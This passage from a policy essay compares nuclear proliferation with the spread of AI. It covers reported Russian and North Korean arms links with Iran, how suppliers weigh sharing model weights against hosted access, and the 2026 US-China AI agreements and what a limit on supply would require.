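Physical evidence indicates that some Russian parts reached Iran. A drone that hit RAF Akrotiri, a British air base in Cyprus, on 2 March contained a Russian Kometa navigation unit, according to DroneXL (2026), which cites British press reports. The war was only days old, so Iran probably had the unit before the war began. But the Kometa resists jamming by using several antennas, which does not require AI.

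Even the most advanced Gerans seem to contain fairly little AI. CSIS mentions one camera with built-in computer vision, but many of the improvements it describes help a human operator see from the drone and steer it. *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (Joja, 2026) reports that Russia delivered parts for fibre-optic drones to Iran, and these drones also depend on a human pilot. Each trails a cable back to its pilot, so jamming can't break the link and the drone has less need to fly itself. Joja writes that Iran has also passed this technology to its proxies in the Middle East, so Russia's help may already have spread beyond the country it chose.

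Russia's advice on drone tactics, which it cannot take back, may have helped Iran more than the hardware. A Western intelligence official told CNN that Russia was sharing tactics from its war in Ukraine. The advice included how many drones to use and how high to fly them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by DroneXL.

Russia also gave Iran information about American ships and aircraft, two officials told the Associated Press, but they had seen no sign that Russia was directing Iran's attacks (Fortune (2026)). Joja reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that Russia was helping Iran. According to a Ukrainian assessment reported in C4ISRNET's *Russia supplies Iran with cyber support, spy imagery to hone attacks*, a Russian satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia days before Iran struck it on 27 March, and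 passed over again the next day. Ukraine has a motive to blame Russia, and the satellite's movements do not prove that Iran received the pictures. The assessment also alleges that Russia gave Iran cyber support, which need not have involved AI.

The Kremlin denied reports that it gave Iran drones and intelligence, according to Shafaq News' *Russia denies reports about supplying Iran with drones and satellite data* (2026). CNN reported that Steve Witkoff, an American envoy, said Washington was taking Russia "at their word" about the intelligence. The denial is hard to believe, given Caine's statement and the part in the wreckage at Akrotiri. Russia almost certainly helped Iran, but there is no good evidence that it gave Iran advanced AI.

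### North Korean workers in Russian drone factories

As many as 25,000 North Koreans may be working in Russia's drone industry, according to a September 2026 report by sanctions monitors from the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries. Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026) adds that they enter Russia on student visas. Ukrainian intelligence gave a lower estimate of up to 12,000 at Alabuga, Russia's best-known drone factory, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026).

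CSIS and the George W. Bush Institute warn, in a study reported by the Korea Times, that these workers could take drone-making skills home. That would be a transfer of know-how, much as Chinese technicians learned from Soviet engineers. But Russia may mainly want their labour and accept that they will learn something. Workers also learn little about designing AI from assembling Geran drones.

North Korea has sent Russia troops, missiles and workers in return for money and whatever technology Russia has shared. About 12,000 North Korean troops went to Russia's Kursk region from autumn 2024, according to Ukrainian figures in the Ukrainian news digest h.ua's *Близько 25 тисяч громадян КНДР працюють на російських дронових підприємствах* (2026). It also reports that North Korea sent new ballistic missiles in August 2026, when 400 of the 8,500 North Korean soldiers in Russia were drone operators.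 North Korean workers in Russia and other countries earned their government as much as $800 million in a year, according to The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026). The monitors found that the government used the money for its nuclear and missile programmes.

The table sorts the main items by how much AI they contain.

| Reported help | Kind | State of the evidence |
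|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models, for anyone | AI capability proper | Certain, but not selective |
| MizarVision's labelled images of American forces | AI-assisted intelligence | Publication is certain; Iran's use of the images is alleged |
| Chinese satellite images for Iran and the Houthis | Intelligence, with no clear role for AI | Alleged by American officials; Beijing rejects the accusations over Iran |
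| Russian satellite images and targeting information for Iran | Intelligence, with no clear role for AI | Several governments say so; Russia denies it |
| Russian drones and parts for Iran | Ordinary arms, perhaps with some AI | One part recovered; drone deliveries alleged; Russia denies them |
| Drone-making experience for North Korean workers | Ordinary arms know-how | Workers' presence well supported; effect at home uncertain |

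### Comparison with Pakistan's bomb

China helped Pakistan get the bomb mainly because both opposed India. Russia and Iran also have a common enemy, the United States. In a March Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, an official said Moscow was probably happy to get "some payback" for American aid to Ukraine. But Russia gives up more by helping Iran than China did by sharing its bomb design, since every drone Russia sends to Iran is one it cannot fire at Ukraine. This puzzled the American defence official who spoke to AP, and it may explain why Russia seems to have sent so few.

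China and Russia also received technology from these partners. Pakistan gave China European centrifuge technology, and Iran sold Russia the Shahed. China apparently let Pakistan keep its uranium out of gratitude, but Iranian officials were "deeply disappointed", according to AP, when Moscow did not help them during their 2025 conflict with Israel.

China's motives towards Iran are less clear. Iran supplies China with oil, but Beijing wants to look like a peacemaker. President Xi Jinping was also due at the White House on 24 September, two weeks after the accusation about the Jordan attack became public. In the 1980s, too, China denied arming a partner while it negotiated with Washington. This time the United States imposed sanctions, but on companies rather than the Chinese government.

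### What would count as proof?

Physical evidence in the Pakistani case included design papers and traces of nuclear material. The closest equivalent for AI would be a copy of an unpublished Chinese model on a partner's computers. Account records could show that a foreign intelligence service had used a hosted model with its safeguards off. Contracts or engineers' testimony could show that a supplier had installed a model for a partner's military. An AI-assisted cyberattack would prove much less, because the attackers could have downloaded a published model themselves.

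The lack of public proof is only weak evidence that no transfer has happened. Many American files on China's help to Pakistan stayed secret for decades. Hosted access would be especially hard to detect, since the model never leaves the supplier's computers. Still, there have probably been few secret transfers so far. Russia's models are well behind the best American and Chinese ones, so it has little to offer. China has much better models, but its partners can already download many of them.

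## Do the reasons for sharing or withholding the bomb apply to AI?

China and Russia seem to have given their partners little advanced AI, and the United States has given its allies only hosted access to its best hacking models. The reasons that led governments to share or withhold nuclear technology partly explain this caution. But most of those reasons are stronger or weaker for AI than for nuclear technology, depending on whether the supplier keeps the model on its own computers or hands over the weights.

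### Does an ally's AI limit its supplier?

Kroenig thinks powerful states withhold the bomb because they could no longer safely invade a country that had one. No AI model has yet given a small country that kind of protection. An army can still invade a country whose hackers use Mythos, although good drones and targeting software would increase the invader's losses.

The supplier may lose some of its ability to spy. The National Security Agency has tested Mythos for espionage, and once an ally repairs a software flaw, American spies can no longer use it against that ally. Anthropic's partners have found so many flaws that the loss could become significant. Yet the US government let the project expand abroad. When it stepped in, it cited the risk that China or Russia might get the models, and it showed no sign of worrying that allies were becoming too strong.

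AI that helped design a biological weapon would be different, because a government with such a weapon might be able to deter an invader. A much more capable future model might also give a partner military advantages that the supplier would regret sharing. Hosting the model itself reduces both risks for the supplier, which can cut off access in a quarrel, but the partner would keep any weapon design it had already obtained.

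### Common enemies and rival offers

The supplier and recipient had a common enemy in all four main nuclear cases, and Russia's help to Iran fits this pattern. American decisions on chips do not fit it, since they favoured the United Arab Emirates over Thailand, a treaty ally.

A supplier can also be less sure with AI than with a bomb that it is arming a partner only against a common enemy. Pakistan's bomb threatened India and hardly anyone else. A hacking model finds flaws in software that the whole world uses, so a partner could use it against banks in the supplier's own country. The supplier has some chance of noticing this if it hosts the model, but almost none if it has handed over the weights.

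Competition for followers looks like a stronger motive for sharing AI than it was for sharing the bomb. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 mainly developing countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington would put American best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to Lawder of Reuters. This resembles the rivalry of the 1950s, when each superpower offered its followers research reactors.

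That rivalry spread reactors more readily than bombs, and the June export controls suggest a similar limit for AI. For 18 days, Washington put control of two models ahead of its plan to have allies build on American AI. But a research reactor could not be used as a bomb, while a general-purpose AI model given away to win customers may, like GLM-5.3, be dangerous as released. Competition for followers can therefore spread a dangerous capability even if neither government means to arm anyone.

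### Who could stop a supplier?

States under a superpower's protection have been wary of supplying nuclear technology because the superpower could punish them for it. American allies depend on the United States for advanced chips and the best models as well as for protection, so Washington has more ways to punish an ally that passes on dangerous AI. The November chip rule shows that Washington will restrict friendly countries when it fears China might benefit.

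The United States has less of this leverage over China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were building their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Even so, threatening to cut off chips puts little pressure on a country that buys few of them. Smaller suppliers can also escape American pressure by downloading a Chinese open-weight model, training it further for hacking and selling the result.

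### Retransfer and the partner that breaks away

Retransfer is much harder to prevent with AI because model weights can be copied. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner with a copy has a 5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. With ten partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, within a year and about 64 percent within two. A single leak could release the whole model, whereas a partner that was just as careless with uranium could lose only its own share.

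A leaked hacking tool can do harm quickly. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a National Security Agency tool. About a month later North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. No ally had passed EternalBlue on, but the case is a fair guide to the risk a government takes in sharing something others can copy.

Hosted access avoids most of this risk. A partner can pass on answers or lend out its login, but it cannot pass on the model. The harm from leaked weights is also limited in time, because open-weight models have recently been only about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. A leak would mostly give attackers early access to capabilities they could soon download anyway. This is less reassuring for biology, because dangerous methods there can't be patched the way software flaws can.

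The fear that a partner will break away seems weaker for AI than it was for the bomb. In 1969 Soviet leaders faced a Chinese arsenal that Soviet engineers had helped start more than ten years earlier. If the Soviet Union had instead been supplying access to a hosted AI model, it could have cut China off in 1960 and left it with very little. A partner that has the weights would keep the model, but after ten years the model would be badly out of date. In the meantime, the partner could train newer models on the old model's answers, although users of a hosted model can also do this if the host does not notice.

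The partner, by contrast, fears being cut off. After the June shutdown, allied governments know that Washington can withdraw a hosted model overnight, so those that can afford it have a reason to ask for the weights or build their own models. De Gaulle refused American missiles partly because he did not want a force that depended on another country.

### Can the victim tell who supplied the attacker?

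Lieber and Press argue that no government would give terrorists a nuclear weapon, because the victim would probably find out who supplied it. This reason is much weaker for AI used in cyberattacks. The damage is usually smaller, so the victim has less cause to retaliate, and the attackers could have downloaded a similar model themselves. Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, but he did not say that Beijing had supplied them.

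Hosting the model is the safest form of supply, but it is also the easiest to prove because it creates records that an employee or a spy could reveal. A government that wants to deny its part would do better to give a proxy a modified open-weight model.

A biological attack that killed thousands would lead to an enormous investigation, and a contagious disease could spread to the supplier's own people. That second danger hardly applied to giving away a nuclear bomb, and it should make a government reluctant to help even a loyal proxy with biological weapons.

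### Adding up the reasons

The earlier inequality combines these reasons. A supplier shares if the gain from constraining a rival (G) exceeds the sum of its lost freedom of action (F), the expected harm from a retransfer or a break (R) and the expected punishment (P). Suppose a government is choosing one policy for ten allies. All the numbers are invented except the 40 percent, which comes from the calculation above.

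| | Hosted access | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| G | 7 | 10 |
| F | 1 | 2 |
| R | 10% chance of losing 10 = 1 | 40% chance of losing 20 = 8 |
| P | 25% chance of losing 8 = 2 | 12.5% chance of losing 8 = 1 |
| F + R + P | 4 | 11 |
| Decision | Share | Refuse |

Handing over the weights brings a larger gain and less risk of exposure, but R outweighs both, so the government withholds them. In a war, the gain might rise to 20, and the same government would then hand them over.

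If anyone can download an open-weight model nearly as good as the one being shared, a leak does less harm, but the partner also gains less from special treatment. Suppose G falls to 3, F to 1 and the loss from a leak to 5. R is then 2 and the total cost is 4, so the government still refuses, but now because it has little to offer.

### Do rivals share an interest in keeping AI from terrorists?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the reasons for withholding the bomb also apply to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. They expect AI powers to want to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help them make a biological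 weapon or attack a power grid. They propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models.

The argument is convincing for groups that threaten both powers. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts agreed that terrorist attacks using AI could endanger both the United States and China. The argument is less convincing for groups that threaten only one power. The Afghan resistance of the 1980s threatened only Moscow, and Washington armed it. The shared interest in withholding hacking tools may therefore cover fewer groups than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope.

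Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt the nuclear comparison itself. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, and that governments cannot control it by guarding a scarce material. They are right about most AI, and banning the spread of capable models in general would be like banning the spread of computers. But their objection is weaker against a rule for a few hacking models with their safeguards removed, because these are more like weapons and few organisations can build them.

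Some authors want the United States to supply its allies generously with AI. Ferren wants allies to be able to repair their software before attackers catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more ambitious proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace.

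Amodei has a commercial interest in this policy because his company sells the technology. He has applied part of it himself. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that he refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and that Project Glasswing included no Chinese institutions.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

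Bessent gave the clearest official statement on non-state actors on 14 May, during a summit in Beijing. He told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He also said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. Five days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue, but did not give the same purpose.

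By September the American aim had become broader and vaguer. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). On 24 September, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi told President Trump that their countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump had posted a few hours earlier that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that week he told the United Nations that his country would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

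The two governments published their agreement over the next two days. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are almost identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The agreement sets up a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next session due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other.

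Neither version of the AI agreement mentions non-state actors, partner states or proxies. Xi's phrase "misuse and abuse" could cover terrorists, but each government could also apply it to the other's friends and exempt its own. The two sides were more specific about nuclear weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both said Iran should keep its commitment not to develop them.

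In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned that their interests "will not always coincide", as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports. He did not offer to slow American development, and the published extracts do not mention supplying AI to other countries.

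Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said only that the countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even in Bessent's version, it covers only how the two countries use AI in their own operations, so either could still give a proxy a drone that picks its own targets.

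MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay this modest, with experts sharing ways of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining over limits. Their precedent is the 2024 statement by President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted that for its own reasons, so neither had to trust the other.

Parallel statements of this kind could work in the case of terrorists, since each power already has reasons to refuse them. They are unlikely to work for proxies, because a sponsor would have to give up something useful and would want proof that its rival had done the same. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a proposal by the analyst Paul Triolo for red lines on several subjects, including "third-party/non-state actor use", but consider it too ambitious until the two countries trust each other more.

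### What a limit on supply would need

Negotiators would first have to define a transfer. A rule based on custody, like the NPT's, could ban handing over weights but allow hosted access. That would leave a large gap, because a host can remove a model's safeguards and let a partner use it for attacks. A better definition would cover both the weights and any access without safeguards. Negotiators would also have to decide whether publishing a model counts as a transfer. China would probably resist a rule that counted it, since its companies rely on publication to win users abroad.

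The definition would also need a threshold. The NPT could use a nuclear explosion as its test for a nuclear-weapon state, but a threshold based on a hacking-test score would be out of date within months. The US government uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models, and it is unlikely to show those tests to China. The two countries cannot limit dangerous models until they agree on how to recognise one, so the exchange on testing that Bessent described is useful.

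Detection would be harder than with nuclear weapons, because copying a model leaves nothing missing for inspectors to notice. Governments can watch for large data centres, but a small team of hackers would not need one. Account records could show whether a host had given a partner unrestricted access, but neither power would readily open them to the other. The new incident channel might help after an attack, because the victim could ask whether the other government had supplied the attackers. The answer would be worth little without evidence, because a government could lie, as Zia did when he gave Washington his word of honour about Pakistan's bomb.

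The rule for proxies would be the hardest to agree on. If it banned transfers only to terrorists, every sponsor could claim that its partner was not a terrorist group. The United States calls the Houthis a terrorist group, but they govern much of Yemen's population and claim to be the country's lawful rulers. A ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", the NPT's phrase, would avoid that argument. But it would stop American companies from giving unrestricted models to British government testers, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

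The two powers could instead hold each supplier responsible for whatever its recipients do with a model. They would not need to agree on who is a terrorist, and a supplier would have a good reason to prefer hosted access, which would let it see and stop an attack. But a government that had secretly armed a proxy would deny it, so this rule would also depend on detecting such transfers.
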